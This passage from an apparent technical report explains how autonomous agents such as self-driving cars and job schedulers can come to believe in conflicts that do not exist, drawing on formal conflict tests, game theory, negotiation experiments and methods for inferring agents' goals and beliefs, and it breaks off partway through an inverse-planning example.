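With B's help, A can meet all its goals in both kinds of world. For example, if B moved one cell less than usual in the first time step and A changed lanes at time step 3, a slow B would be one cell behind A and a fast B two cells ahead. All three of A's goals therefore go into step 3 of the procedure.

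But B plans to keep its speed. If B is fast, A can still change lane at step 3, because B is three cells ahead by then. If B is slow, it stays level with A and occupies the cell A needs at every step. All of A's plans fail in the worlds where B is slow, so A believes it is in a possible conflict.

### Checking and explaining with a solver

The program has to test whether pieces of evidence are consistent and whether strategies meet their goals. Damm and colleagues show that an ordinary satisfiability solver can check the evidence. Labelled statements such as "radar: B is fast" and "map: the road has two lanes" can belong to the same node exactly when they are compatible without their labels. This method works only if the statements themselves contain no beliefs, so it does not cover "message: B believes the road is clear".

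The solver can also help explain why a plan fails. In a world where B is slow, the program adds the claim that the two cars' plans meet all the goals. The statements now contradict each other. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the statements that is contradictory by itself. A core is minimal if removing any one statement would remove the contradiction.

If A plans to change lane at step 3, a minimal core contains the camera's evidence that B is level with A, the lidar's measurement of B's speed, both cars' plans and the goal of avoiding a collision. The obstacle is the reason A has to change lane, but it is not in the core, because the cars would collide even if the road were clear. Of the two measurements in the core, only the lidar's speed measurement conflicts with another source, so A should check the lidar first.

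The reasons may be incomplete, because a plan can fail for several independent reasons and the program stops examining a plan at its first failure. The program therefore has to run the test again after A corrects one piece of evidence. Damm and colleagues also allow a simpler version, which they use to argue that the search always ends. It returns every statement involved in the failed run, which is easier to compute but less useful as an explanation.

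They tried the procedure in a Java program that uses the solver Yices. Their toy highway example uses a separate variant of the Yices file for each maximal consistent set of evidence. They represent a message between the cars as an added constraint, for instance that B has told A it will slow down at step 4. The case study shows that the checks can run on a small example. However, neither the paper nor the technical report gives running times or model sizes, so the case study provides no evidence that the checks would be fast enough for real traffic.

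### Comparing the verdicts

One special world in the framework represents the truth, and each of its states is linked to the worlds A considers possible there. This supports a comparison between actual and believed conflict, which the 2019 paper does not carry out. A builder can do so by applying the three-condition test for actual conflict to the true world and comparing the result with A's verdict. The car that has drawn level with A can produce all four cases:

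| B's true speed | A's evidence | Actual conflict? | A's verdict | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Radar: fast. Lidar: slow | Yes | Possible conflict | Actual and believed |
| Slow | Radar: fast. No lidar | Yes | No conflict | Unnoticed |
| Fast | Radar: fast. Lidar: slow | No | Possible conflict | Mistaken |
| Fast | Radar: fast. No lidar | No | No conflict | No conflict |

In the mistaken case, B is actually fast and the lidar is wrong. B will be three cells ahead by step 3, so both cars can meet all their goals. But A cannot rule out that B is slow, and no plan of A's would work if it were.

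In the unnoticed case, the lidar has failed and the radar wrongly measures a slow B as fast. A considers only worlds in which B pulls ahead, so its plan to change lane at step 3 passes the test. But B is actually still level with A at step 3, so the cars collide if both carry out their plans.

In the mistaken case, the faulty lidar causes a false alarm, but A still considers the true world possible. In the unnoticed case, A does not consider the true world possible and has no contradictory evidence. By definition, A cannot overlook an actual conflict over the goals it is pursuing if its possible worlds include the true one, with B's true goals. No joint strategy meets both cars' goals in that world, so that world alone rules out every plan of A's.

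A may still miss a conflict over a goal it has already given up. Suppose A is unsure whether the left lane is closed ahead. It cannot guarantee a lane change in every world it considers possible, even with B's help, so its best achievable goal might be to stop safely behind the obstacle. Stopping does not interfere with B, so the test finds no conflict. But if the lane is actually open and B is slow, the two cars' original goals conflict.

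A cannot make this comparison, because it has no access to the true world. A designer can make it in a simulator, and an investigator can attempt it afterwards if both cars' logs and goals are available. They have to repeat the test with the worlds B considers possible to fill in B's copy of the table.

### When the test finds too much conflict

The two tests can disagree even when A is not wrong about anything. In the technical report's example with four goals, A wants to pull out ahead of B if B is slow in at least one of the next three steps, and to wait if B stays fast. Whatever speed B chooses, some plan suits A and leaves B free to drive as it likes. But A has to start before it knows B's choice, and no single plan works for every choice B could make, so Damm and colleagues count this as a believed conflict.

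The narrowing road gives the same result even if both cars know all the facts. Whether A plans to go first or to wait, B might plan to do the same, so the test discards both of A's plans, although the cars' goals are compatible.

A believed conflict, as defined here, is one that exists in the worlds agent A considers possible. The builder can check for one by running the three-condition test in each of those worlds, using the goals A attributes to B there.

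| Situation | Incompatible goals in any of A's worlds? | Verdict in Damm and colleagues' test | Why A has no safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is level with A and may be slow | Yes | Possible conflict | A slow B blocks the lane |
| A's preferred timing depends on B's speed | No | Possible conflict | A does not know B's choice |
| Two cars meet at a narrowing road | No | Possible conflict | The cars might choose different solutions |

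Only the first row can be a mistaken conflict, and only if B is actually fast. In the other two rows, A needs to know B's plan, and telling A more about B's goals would not help. The broader test makes sense for a car, which has to find out whether it can proceed without asking B anything. But an engineer who used it to diagnose mistaken beliefs would blame A's beliefs for coordination failures.

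The builder should also record how many of the worlds A considers contain the conflict. If only some do, a better measurement may show whether the conflict is actual. If all of them do, either the conflict is actual or A has made an error that affects every world it considers.

### The limits of the 2019 method

Damm and colleagues left higher-order beliefs out of the method to keep the presentation simple, though they say their logic could express them. Instead, A assumes that B takes one of the worlds A considers possible to be the real one. In the technical report's example of a belief this excludes, A thinks there may be an obstacle on the road but believes that B thinks the road is clear. B would then drive on, but in A's analysis B plans for the obstacle in every world that contains one, so A may expect B to brake when it won't.

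This omission also matters in the processor pool, where the test finds no believed conflict for a wary-2 agent. That agent is right about the other agent's goal and grabs only because of a second-order doubt, so a finding of "no believed conflict" does not predict that the agents will share.

The method also handles only two agents and treats all others as part of a hostile environment. Suppose three cars each need a gap in the next lane, which has only two. Testing the cars in pairs would not properly reveal the conflict. Any two fit if the third stays away, but if the third may do anything, it could take a gap that either of them needs. The builder therefore has to model all three cars' goals.

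A verdict applies only to the moment when the program runs the test. The program assumes that A's evidence stays the same during the calculation, which may be wrong if the calculation is slow. At each step in the technical report's model, a car can change lane or stay, and can accelerate, brake or keep its speed, which makes six combinations. Over five steps, each car has 7,776 fixed plans, so there are about 60 million pairs of plans for the two cars. If a plan can also respond to one yes-or-no reading before each step, one car alone has about 10^48 possible plans. Damm and colleagues did not aim for efficiency, but a usable version would have to avoid examining the plans one by one.

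### Beliefs that change over time

Astrid Rakow, a member of the group, extended the analysis from a single moment to a whole manoeuvre in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*. Her model includes a belief formation function, which specifies what a system believes after every possible series of observations, given the knowledge it trusts at the time. The model also represents the true world separately, so a designer can trace how the system's beliefs diverge from the facts and return to them.

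In her example, a car wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. If the oncoming car is fast, it will be out of the way in time, but if it is slow, the two will collide. The first car cannot measure the other's speed, but it believes that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow. Its sensor confuses the two colours at a distance but tells them apart correctly close up.

At first, the car is therefore wrong about whether it can turn. But it has to drive one cell forward either way, and then it sees the true colour and corrects its belief before it has to choose, so the mistake does no harm. A builder who tests for conflict only once might record a mistaken conflict that would disappear before it affected any action.

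Rakow then supposes that the sensor always confuses the colours. An engineer could program the car to turn whenever it believes the oncoming car is slow, and this would work every time. But the car's beliefs would predict a collision at each successful turn. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a system's beliefs are correct.

Rakow excludes such cases from what she calls autonomous-decisive systems. In these systems, every action must belong to a strategy that is best according to the system's current beliefs, and the same action must suit every situation the system considers possible. The system must also do at least as well as any strategy that works directly from its observations. A car that is unsure of its position can fail these requirements if it should turn now in one possible situation and drive straight in another.

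The algorithm in her decidability proof also checks for this property, for goals down to a chosen rank on the system's priority list. If a suitable way of forming beliefs exists, it can construct that too. The designer must first specify the true world, the system's sensors, its trusted knowledge and a finite set of possible beliefs.

The method compares beliefs with the truth, but it treats the oncoming car as part of a hostile environment, with no goals or beliefs. It can therefore show that a car is wrong about whether it can turn, but not whether the two cars' goals conflict. To track mistaken conflicts over time, a builder would have to combine Rakow's changing beliefs with the 2019 model of B's goals. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues returned to conflicts between road users in 2025, but used their looser definition of conflict.

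### Deciding what an agent needs to know

A later report in the same line of work, *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023), considers which information a system needs. A combination of observations, knowledge and possible beliefs is relevant if leaving out any part of it would make the system do worse. A car approaching a pedestrian crossing has to slow down however many pedestrians there are. But the number becomes relevant if the car is also meant to minimise its travel time, because a large group may make a detour worthwhile. The colour of the pedestrians' shirts is irrelevant in both cases.

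The method is for designers, who have to choose sensors and built-in knowledge before a system is used. It might also shorten the search for conflicts, since two worlds that differ only in irrelevant details don't need separate checks. On the highway, B's speed is relevant if A has to pull out without braking, but not if A only wants to wait safely behind the obstacle. In the processor pool, the other agent's goal is relevant to a sharing type but not to a grabbing type.

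## How a mistaken belief produces a real clash and survives it

A builder who has written down the agents' goals and beliefs can predict what the agents will do. The next step is to ask whether the agents will learn from the outcome, because a false belief does far more damage if it lasts for years than if a single encounter corrects it.

### How a small fear spreads

In the processor pool, a sharing type grabs if it believes the chance that the other agent will grab is above 1/3. Every sharing type has the same threshold, so a 1 per cent chance of meeting a grabbing type does not by itself change anyone's action. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that a 1 per cent chance can be enough to make everyone aggressive if the threshold varies from agent to agent. They credit the economist Thomas Schelling with first stating the argument clearly, in 1960.

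In the model, two countries decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. Each country alone knows its own cost of building, c. If only one country builds, it gains μ from being ahead and the other loses d.

| | Other builds | Other does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −c | μ − c |
| Do not build | −d | 0 |

The loss d is larger than any possible cost, so a country that is sure the other will build does best to build too. Building is the dominant action for a country whose cost is below μ. All other countries would most like neither side to build.

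A country that believes the other will build with probability p expects a payoff of (1 − p)μ − c from building and −pd from not building, so it builds if c is less than (1 − p)μ + pd. If its cost c is low, even a small p is enough to make it build.

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, d is 10 and μ is 0.08. Building is dominant for only 1 per cent of countries. Every country knows this, so p is at least 0.01, and building becomes the best choice for any country with a cost below 0.99 × 0.08 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.18. That is 2.2 per cent of countries. Now p is at least 0.022, which raises the limit to 0.30, and so on.

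| Round of reasoning | Countries whose only rational choice is to build |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 15 | 100% |

Baliga and Sjöström give a general condition for this result, called the multiplier condition. It requires that F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the probability that a country's cost is c or less. If the condition holds, every country builds in the only Bayesian equilibrium, for any μ above zero, however small.

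The proof starts by supposing that some countries don't build. Then there must be a cut-off cost c* below which countries build and above which they don't. A country exactly at the cut-off is indifferent, and it expects the other to build with probability F(c*), so c* = (1 − F(c*))μ + F(c*)d. The first term is positive, so c* is greater than F(c*)d, which contradicts the multiplier condition. If the two countries have different cut-offs, the same argument works for the lower one.

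The condition fails if low-cost countries are rare enough. Suppose F(c) is (c/8)² and μ is 0.8, so that building is again dominant for 1 per cent of countries. The fear then spreads to 1.3 per cent and stops, and there is an equilibrium in which the rest do not build. The condition also fails if each country knows roughly what the other's cost is. Uncertainty about only one country's cost is not enough to rule out peace, because a peaceful equilibrium exists if the other's cost is public and not too low. With the evenly spread costs above, the public cost must be at least 0.18, which is true of almost 98 per cent of countries.

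Every country in this model is right about how common dangerous countries are. Yet in 98 per cent of pairs, both countries build even though their first choice is that neither does. The countries are fully rational, whereas the political scientist Robert Jervis had blamed such spirals on irrationality. The spiral depends on their reasoning many steps ahead. If they all stopped reasoning after five rounds and expected everyone else to hold back, only 8 per cent would build. Baliga and Sjöström also find that talk can sometimes stop the spiral.

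Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that an agent that expects aggression becomes more aggressive if conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it becomes more likely to back down. If two grabs in the processor pool crashed both sets of jobs, each agent would get −1 instead of 2. A sharing type would then share even with a known grabbing type, since sharing would give it 0 rather than −1, so a false belief about the other's goal could no longer make it grab.

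### Why the clash leaves the belief intact

Suppose A and B are both sharing types, and B sees A's reservation before making its own. A assigns probability 0.6 to B being a grabbing type. If A grabs, either type of B will grab in reply, so A gets 2. If A shares, it gets 4 from a sharing type and 0 from a grabbing type, so its expected payoff is 1.6. A therefore grabs, and B grabs in reply.

We can use Bayes' rule in odds form to work out what A should learn from this. The odds that B is a grabbing type after an observation are the earlier odds times the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the observation if B is a grabbing type, divided by its probability if B is a sharing type. Both types answer a grab by grabbing, so the ratio is 1 and A's odds stay at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. After a thousand encounters like this one, A still gives probability 0.6 to B being a grabbing type.

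If A had shared once, it would have learned the other agent's type, because a sharing type would have shared in reply and a grabbing type would have grabbed. A never sees this evidence because it always grabs.

The belief can grow stronger if A reasons badly. Suppose A forgets that B is responding to A's own grab, and assumes that a sharing type would grab only one time in ten. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and A's odds rise from 1.5 to 15, or a probability of 0.94. A second encounter raises the probability to 0.99. A's log would record more observations and rising confidence, even though none of the observations contained any information about B's goal.

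Game theorists call the stable version of this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. They may be wrong about what would happen after a move that nobody makes. Suppose A is certain that B will grab no matter what A does, so A always grabs. Every encounter confirms A's belief about how B answers a grab, and no encounter tests its belief about how B answers a share. A Nash equilibrium is stricter, because A's strategy must be a best response to B's actual strategy. If B would answer a share by sharing, A's best response is to share.

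*Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) refines self-confirming equilibrium for players who have information about each other's payoffs. If A knew B's payoffs and knew that B was rational, A could work out, without trying it, that B would share in reply. So A's error about B's response can last only if A is also wrong or unsure about B's goal or rationality.

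Sasaki and Kijima's *Preservation of Misperceptions* reaches a similar result for hypergames. It calls a hypergame stable if some outcome is an equilibrium in every agent's perceived game, which is the strong equilibrium described earlier. At such an outcome, each agent sees the others do what it expected and has no reason to revise its perceived game. If A mistakes B for a grabbing type and both choose simultaneously, mutual grabbing is such an outcome, but both agents would be surprised if A grabbed while B shared.

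Sasaki and Kijima prove that, when agents misperceive only each other's payoffs, every outcome that is stable in this sense is also an equilibrium of the game with the true payoffs. An engineer therefore can't rule out a mistake by finding that two agents' behaviour is an equilibrium given their true goals. In one of their examples, a misperception can keep both agents at the outcome each ranks third of four, although the outcome both rank first would be an equilibrium if they saw each other's payoffs correctly.

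A misperception lasts indefinitely only under two further assumptions. An agent receives no information unless it looks for some, and both agents accept the outcome without frustration. A frustrated agent may start asking questions even if nothing surprised it. A scheduler doesn't get frustrated, but a low-throughput alarm could have the same effect.

### What leads an agent to try sharing

Grabbing maximises A's payoff in the current encounter, but A may meet B again. Sharing once lowers A's expected payoff by 0.4, from 2 to 1.6. It also gives A a 0.4 chance of discovering that B is a sharing type, which would raise A's payoff from 2 to 4 in every later encounter. The average gain is 0.8 per later encounter, so sharing once is worthwhile if A expects to meet B even once more.

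The more strongly A suspects that B is a grabbing type, the more encounters must follow a trial to make it worthwhile. If A puts the probability at 0.9, more than 8 must follow, and at 0.99, more than 98. If A is certain, it never tries. These figures assume that a grabbing type reveals itself at the first opportunity. A grabbing type that looked ahead might share for a while to keep A sharing, which would suit A equally well until B stopped.

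Accidents can replace a deliberate trial. If 2 per cent of A's attempts to grab fail and reserve only half the pool, A has an 87 per cent chance of seeing how B responds to a share at least once in 100 encounters.

*Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) describes a different way out, in which agents try cooperation because conflict has stopped providing evidence about the other side. Each of two groups consists entirely of normal members, who want to cooperate if the other side does, or entirely of bad ones, who are always aggressive. The groups take turns over many periods, with a new member acting each time. That member sees only a signal of the previous member's action, and with probability π a cooperative action looks aggressive. In the processor pool, the members could be two companies' schedulers, which take turns and keep only the last line of the log, where a share is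 sometimes recorded as a grab.

Suppose a scheduler sees a grab in the first period after a fresh start. Either the other company's schedulers are bad, or the log is wrong about this one action. If it sees a grab much later, there is another explanation. A single wrong entry at any time since the start could have set off a chain of grabs, each in response to the last. The probability of at least one such error by period t is 1 − (1 − π)^t, which approaches 1. If b is the initial probability that the other group is bad, a normal scheduler that sees a grab in period t gives this probability to the other group being bad:

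b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − (1 − π)^t))

With b = 0.2, π = 0.05 and the payoffs of a sharing type, the belief changes as follows:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the other group is bad | 83% | 72% | 64% | 57% | 52% | 49% | 45% |

A scheduler shares if 4 × 0.95 × (1 − belief) exceeds 2, which happens when its belief is below 47 per cent. In period 7, it therefore shares even after seeing a grab. If the other group is normal and the log records the share correctly, both sides go back to sharing until another wrong log entry starts the next conflict.

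Rarer errors can lengthen these conflicts. If the log is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, a grab is stronger evidence of a bad group, and the schedulers don't try sharing again until period 30. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that conflict between two normal groups still causes a substantial loss as the error rate approaches zero, unless the initial fear of a bad group also approaches zero.

The cycles do not depend on schedulers counting periods. If they cannot tell how long the interaction has lasted, they try sharing at random, with a probability of about 14 per cent after each grab they see in this example. They also keep trying if each scheduler sees the last ten or the last hundred signals. But the model requires some forgetting, because a group that could see that a misreading of its own action had started the conflict would know that the other side's grabs revealed nothing, and would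 return to sharing at once. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point to conflicts that ended, such as the one in Northern Ireland, but these only illustrate the model, since wars can end for many other reasons.

Uninformative conflict leads schedulers to share here but left A grabbing forever in the earlier example, because the agents would act differently without any evidence. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that the initial fear is low enough for agents to share, so the agents stop fighting once the fighting no longer counts as evidence against the other side. A started with a probability of 0.6, which was already high enough to make it grab.

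| Assumption | Favours a lasting conflict | Favours correction |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the absence of evidence | Suspicious enough to grab | Trusting enough to share |
| Explanation of the other's grab | It reveals the other's goal | It may be a response or an error |
| Payoffs that count | Only those in this encounter | Those in later encounters too |
| The agent's own actions | It always grabs | It sometimes shares, even by accident |
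| Outcome of play | Every agent expected it | It surprises at least one agent |

None of the conditions on the right guarantees correction. A patient agent that is certain of its false belief has no reason to test it. The other side may also fail to notice a test. *To Match or Not to Match?*, a paper on turning points in negotiation, warns that a cooperative proposal may go unnoticed after a period of hard bargaining.

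### People who miss compatible interests

Negotiation experiments provide evidence that people believe in conflicts that don't exist. The experimenters set the payoffs, so they know which interests are compatible. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes a simulation by the psychologist Leigh Thompson in which pairs negotiated over eight issues. On two of the issues, both sides wanted the same outcome, yet 39 per cent of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two. Those who did agree on it often thought they had beaten the other side. The good result didn't correct their belief that their interests were opposed, because they could explain it as a victory.

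Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that such agreements were pervasive. They also note that people sometimes settle for a worse outcome even when they realise their interests are compatible, so false beliefs can't explain every case.

A false belief at the start need not do much harm. In two studies reported in *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990), most negotiators began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Most learning about the other side's interests happened within the first few minutes, and negotiators who learned early earned more than those who learned late. People who see the available gains as fixed do not look for shared interests, according to *The Bamberg Trucking Game*, which presents a laboratory task for studying this problem.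 They therefore have less chance to learn that their belief is false.

In *They saw a negotiation*, Thompson (1995) found that neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to detect compatible interests. Holding observers accountable for their judgements made the neutral ones more accurate but made those who took a side less accurate. The two groups of observers remembered the videotaped negotiation equally well, which suggests that they differed in how they interpreted it.

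People also discount cooperative offers from an opponent. Bazerman reports a study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked two groups about an arms reduction proposal. When the interviewer attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56 per cent thought it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union, and 28 per cent thought it favoured both sides equally. When the interviewer implied that President Reagan had made it, the figures were 27 and 45 per cent. Bazerman treats this as a bias, but part of the difference may be reasonable, since people usually propose terms that suit them. Either way, an opponent may learn less from a trial of cooperation than the calculations above assume.

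These experiments do not show how often machines make the same errors. The 39 per cent figure depends on the expectations people brought to one simulation, whereas a scheduler starts with whatever beliefs and learning rule its designers gave it. But engineers can reuse the experimental design by giving two agents compatible goals, recording what each believes about the other, and counting how often they fail to reach the outcome both want.

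### Conflicts that nobody notices

The opposite mistake is to overlook a conflict. Suppose A is a sharing type that thinks B is one too, but B is a grabbing type. If both choose at once, A shares, B grabs and A gets 0, which is 2 less than it would have got by grabbing. But because A shared, it has seen B grab, so it can correct its belief and protect itself next time. When two sharing types wrongly believe they are in conflict, each also loses 2 compared with sharing, but does so in every encounter.

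A can learn this way only if it initially gave a nonzero probability to B being a grabbing type. If that probability was 0, B's grab was impossible under A's model, and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero. Designers can avoid this by never setting such a probability to 0.

B may also hide its goal until the stakes are high. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval accord between Britain and Germany, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one. The British knew they could not easily assess Hitler's military strength, but thought trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler did not intend to keep the agreement, and in 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, boasted that Germany's enemies had left it alone while it armed. In the processor pool, a patient grabbing type and a sharing type would both share while little was at stake. The likelihood ratio is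 again 1, so this time A keeps trusting B without evidence.

Some conflicts never surface. In an example from Sasaki and Kijima, a couple choose between a boxing match and a concert. He prefers boxing and she prefers music, but both would rather go out together than alone. He thinks she likes boxing with him best, and she thinks he has no interest in music. They go to boxing every time, as both expected, and he never finds out that she would rather have gone to the concert. Sasaki and Kijima point out that the two may be happy this way, and that learning the truth could start an argument.

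People sometimes agree to a deal when their interests conflict so much that they should walk away. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* reports two experiments with a property sale in which having no deal was best for both sides. In the first, teams of two or three people walked away significantly more often than individuals. Failing to notice the conflict is only one possible reason to accept a bad deal. In *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion*, participants chose a disadvantageous option more often when it was labeled "Agreement" than when it was labeled "Option A". A scheduler rewarded for completed agreements could likewise accept a bad split even if it was entirely right about what the other agent wanted.

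## Inferring goals and beliefs from what agents do

An outside analyst usually sees only the agents' actions and has to infer their goals and beliefs from them. In the processor pool, a grab is equally consistent with a grabbing type and with a sharing type that expects the other agent to grab. This is an identification problem, because several explanations predict the same observations and more observations of the same kind cannot separate them.

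The problem gets harder when one agent's action depends on what it thinks another wants. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well AI models interpret scenes between two people, gives the example of Alice, who stops Bob from reaching his goal. She may know what he wants and be hindering him, or she may be trying to help him but be wrong about what he wants. The test covers three unknowns: what Alice believes about her surroundings, whether she wants to help or hinder, and what she thinks Bob wants. Each of the 900 questions is about one unknown and includes assumptions about the other two, so that it has a clear answer. People answer almost perfectly, but an engineer working from a log rarely knows two of the three unknowns in advance.

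### What one grab reveals

Suppose 10 per cent of the agents in the pool are grabbing types, and 30 per cent of the sharing types are fearful, meaning they think a grab is likely enough that they grab first. Out of 100 agents, 10 are grabbing types, 27 are fearful sharing types, and 63 are sharing types that share.

If the analyst sees an agent grab, it is one of the 37 that do so, and the probability that it is a grabbing type is 0.10/0.37, or about 27 per cent. This is nearly three times the initial 10 per cent, but fear is still the more likely explanation.

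Both kinds of agent grab again at the next encounter, so after a hundred grabs the probability is still 27 per cent.

### Changing what the agent knows

Suppose the analyst gives the agent credible evidence that its partner will share, such as the partner's final reservation for half the pool. A grabbing type still grabs, because that gives it a payoff of 5 instead of 4, while a sharing type that trusts the evidence shares, because that gives it 4 instead of 3. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the fearful sharing types distrust the evidence and grab anyway.

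| Agents | Number in 100 | Grab at first | Grab again after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing types | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fearful sharing types | 27 | 27 | 2.7 |
| Other sharing types | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of a grabbing type | 10% | 27% | 79% |

If an agent grabs a second time, the probability that it is a grabbing type rises to 0.10/0.127, or about 79 per cent. About two thirds of the agents that grabbed the first time will share the second time, which shows that they are sharing types.

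The method is to change the agent's information, hold its goals and options fixed, and watch whether its behaviour changes. If the agent stops grabbing, fear was probably the cause; otherwise, its goal is the more likely cause.

Economists who study competition between firms use similar reasoning. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a researcher who doesn't assume that firms predict their rivals correctly has to identify both their payoffs and their beliefs. One solution requires a variable that affects what a firm expects of its rival but not the firm's own payoffs (an exclusion restriction), along with reliable estimates of the firm's beliefs at two values of that variable. One application found significant evidence that Burger King held biased beliefs. Assuming unbiased beliefs would have made the effects of competition look much weaker than they were.

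The 79 per cent figure assumes that grabbing types always grab, that sharing types never grab by accident, and that the evidence changes only what the agent expects. The analyst also has to know the starting proportions, perhaps from an audit of agents whose designers have disclosed their goals. If only 1 per cent of agents were grabbing types, two grabs would raise the probability to 25 per cent. With the original proportions, the probability would be 43 per cent if half the fearful sharing types distrusted the evidence.

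The test can separate goals from fears, but it does not show which belief caused the fear, because proof that the partner will share reassures any sharing type that trusts it, whatever the agent feared. To find the mistaken belief, the analyst can start with narrower evidence. For example, proof that the partner wants to share should change the behaviour of a wary-1 agent but not a wary-2 agent.

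### Removing the threat in experiments

Experiments with people have used a related test, which changes the players' options instead of their information. In the preemptive strike game, either of two players can press a red button within 60 seconds. Pressing it costs that player 10 coins and the other player 100, and prevents the other from striking back. If neither presses it, neither loses anything, so the only material reason to press it is fear that the other player will.

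Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, found that 56.5 per cent of players pressed an attack button when both players had one, and 32.4 per cent did when only they had one. An earlier study they cite found 50 and 4 per cent. Removing the threat reduced attacks in both studies, but the remaining attacks need another explanation. Some may have been spiteful, since a successful attack leaves the attacker ahead of the other player, as *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* points out. Others may have come from confusion, since Liu and colleagues excluded 11 of their 151 participants for misreading or misunderstanding the game. The large difference between 4 and 32.4 per cent suggests that an analyst should not borrow such rates from another population.

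The researchers then added a blue button, which cost both players 10 coins and prevented any further attack. When both players could attack, 13.0 per cent now chose red and 46.4 per cent chose blue. *War or Peace?* reports a similar change in the United States, China and Japan, where most participants switched from red to blue. This is good evidence that most of the attacks were defensive, because the blue button protected players just as well and harmed the other player less.

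An engineer could add a protective option to the pool, such as a reservation that secures half the processors against any grab. A fearful sharing type has a reason to choose it. But a grabbing type that expects a grab might choose it too, so the result would be harder to interpret than the information test's.

### Hypergame rationalisation

Trencsenyi (2025), in *Hypergame Rationalisability*, takes an approach that needs no probabilities. A program searches for every combination of perceived games that would make the observed actions rational. The procedure has four steps:

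1. Write down the base game, with every available action and its payoffs, and record the actions the agents took.
2. For each agent, generate all the perceived games that contain its observed action. These may differ in their actions, their preferences or both.
3. Keep the games in which the actions meet a chosen condition, either the strong hypergame equilibrium or the weak one, which tests each agent's action only in that agent's own game.
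4. Combine the remaining games, one for each agent, into hypergames.

Trencsenyi runs the search with answer-set programming, in which the programmer writes facts and logical rules and a solver returns every set of statements that satisfies them. The facts list the players, their actions and the payoffs. One rule marks an action as the first player's best reply if no alternative ranks higher against the same action by the second player. A second rule does the same for the second player, and a third defines an equilibrium as a pair of actions that are best replies to each other. The analyst can then add constraints, such as a list of plausible preferences, without writing a new search algorithm.

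The first case study concerns possible explanations of mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. It fixes the actions and allows four attitudes. A self-interested or hostile player most wants to defect against a cooperator. An altruistic player most wants to cooperate even if the other defects, and a cooperative player most wants both to cooperate. Cooperation is a best reply to cooperation only for altruistic and cooperative players. Each player may have either attitude and attribute either to the other, which gives four perceived games. The program combines these into 16 second-level hypergames. If each player assumes the other shares its attitude, only four first-level hypergames remain.

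In 12 of the 16 hypergames, at least one player is wrong about the other's attitude, yet all 16 explain the same cooperation. The explanations also change what the players want, so they don't show that beliefs alone produced the cooperation.

The second case study is the fall of France. Trencsenyi takes the payoffs from Bennett and Dando's analysis and holds France's perceived game fixed. That game omits the Ardennes attack, so the observed actions can meet only the weak condition. The program finds a single solution, in which Germany expects France to reinforce the north and considers no other French action. Against that deployment, the Ardennes attack is worth 5 to Germany, compared with 3 for attacking in the north and 2 for attacking the Maginot Line, France's border fortifications. The solution agrees with Bennett and Dando's explanation, which assumed that Germany had intelligence about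 the French plans.

The unique solution is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on what the analyst fixed beforehand. Different payoffs, or a different French game, could have produced other solutions. The program's result is therefore not independent evidence of what German commanders believed.

We can apply the procedure to the processor pool by hand. Suppose each agent is either a sharing or a grabbing type and may believe the other is either type. Each agent then has four possible perceived games, which combine into 16 hypergames.

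| Observed actions | Hypergames that meet the weak condition | Hypergames that meet the strong condition |
|---|---|---|
| Both grab | 16 | 16 |
| A grabs, B shares | 4 | 0 |
| Both share | 1 | 1 |

When both agents grab, the procedure rules out none of the hypergames. Twelve contain an actual conflict and four do not, so the analyst cannot tell whether the agents' goals are compatible. When both share, the only remaining explanation is that both want to share and each knows that the other does, at least if neither is planning for later encounters.

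Hypergame rationalisation finds beliefs that could explain the agents' actions, but it doesn't identify which beliefs they held or estimate how likely each explanation is. It can still list the explanations that a further test should distinguish. Suppose the operator has B reserve half the pool and shows A the reservation. If A trusts the evidence and still grabs, A must be a grabbing type, which rules out 8 of the 16 hypergames.

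The program handles only two players who each make a single decision. Trencsenyi describes it as computationally tractable, but two small games provide little evidence about how it would perform with many agents and actions.

### Inverse planning

Inverse planning adds the missing probabilities. The analyst builds a model of how an agent with given goals and beliefs would act, then uses Bayes' rule to reason from the actions to the goals and beliefs:

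P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the analyst calculates the right-hand side for every combination and scales the results to add up to 1. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a noisy choice rule, under which agents usually take the better action. In terms of payoffs, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its expected payoff). With a higher β, the agent chooses the better action more reliably.

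Suppose β is 2 and each agent in the pool expects its partner to share with probability 0.9 or 0.4. As before, 10 per cent of agents are grabbing types. Of each type, 30 per cent hold the more pessimistic belief.

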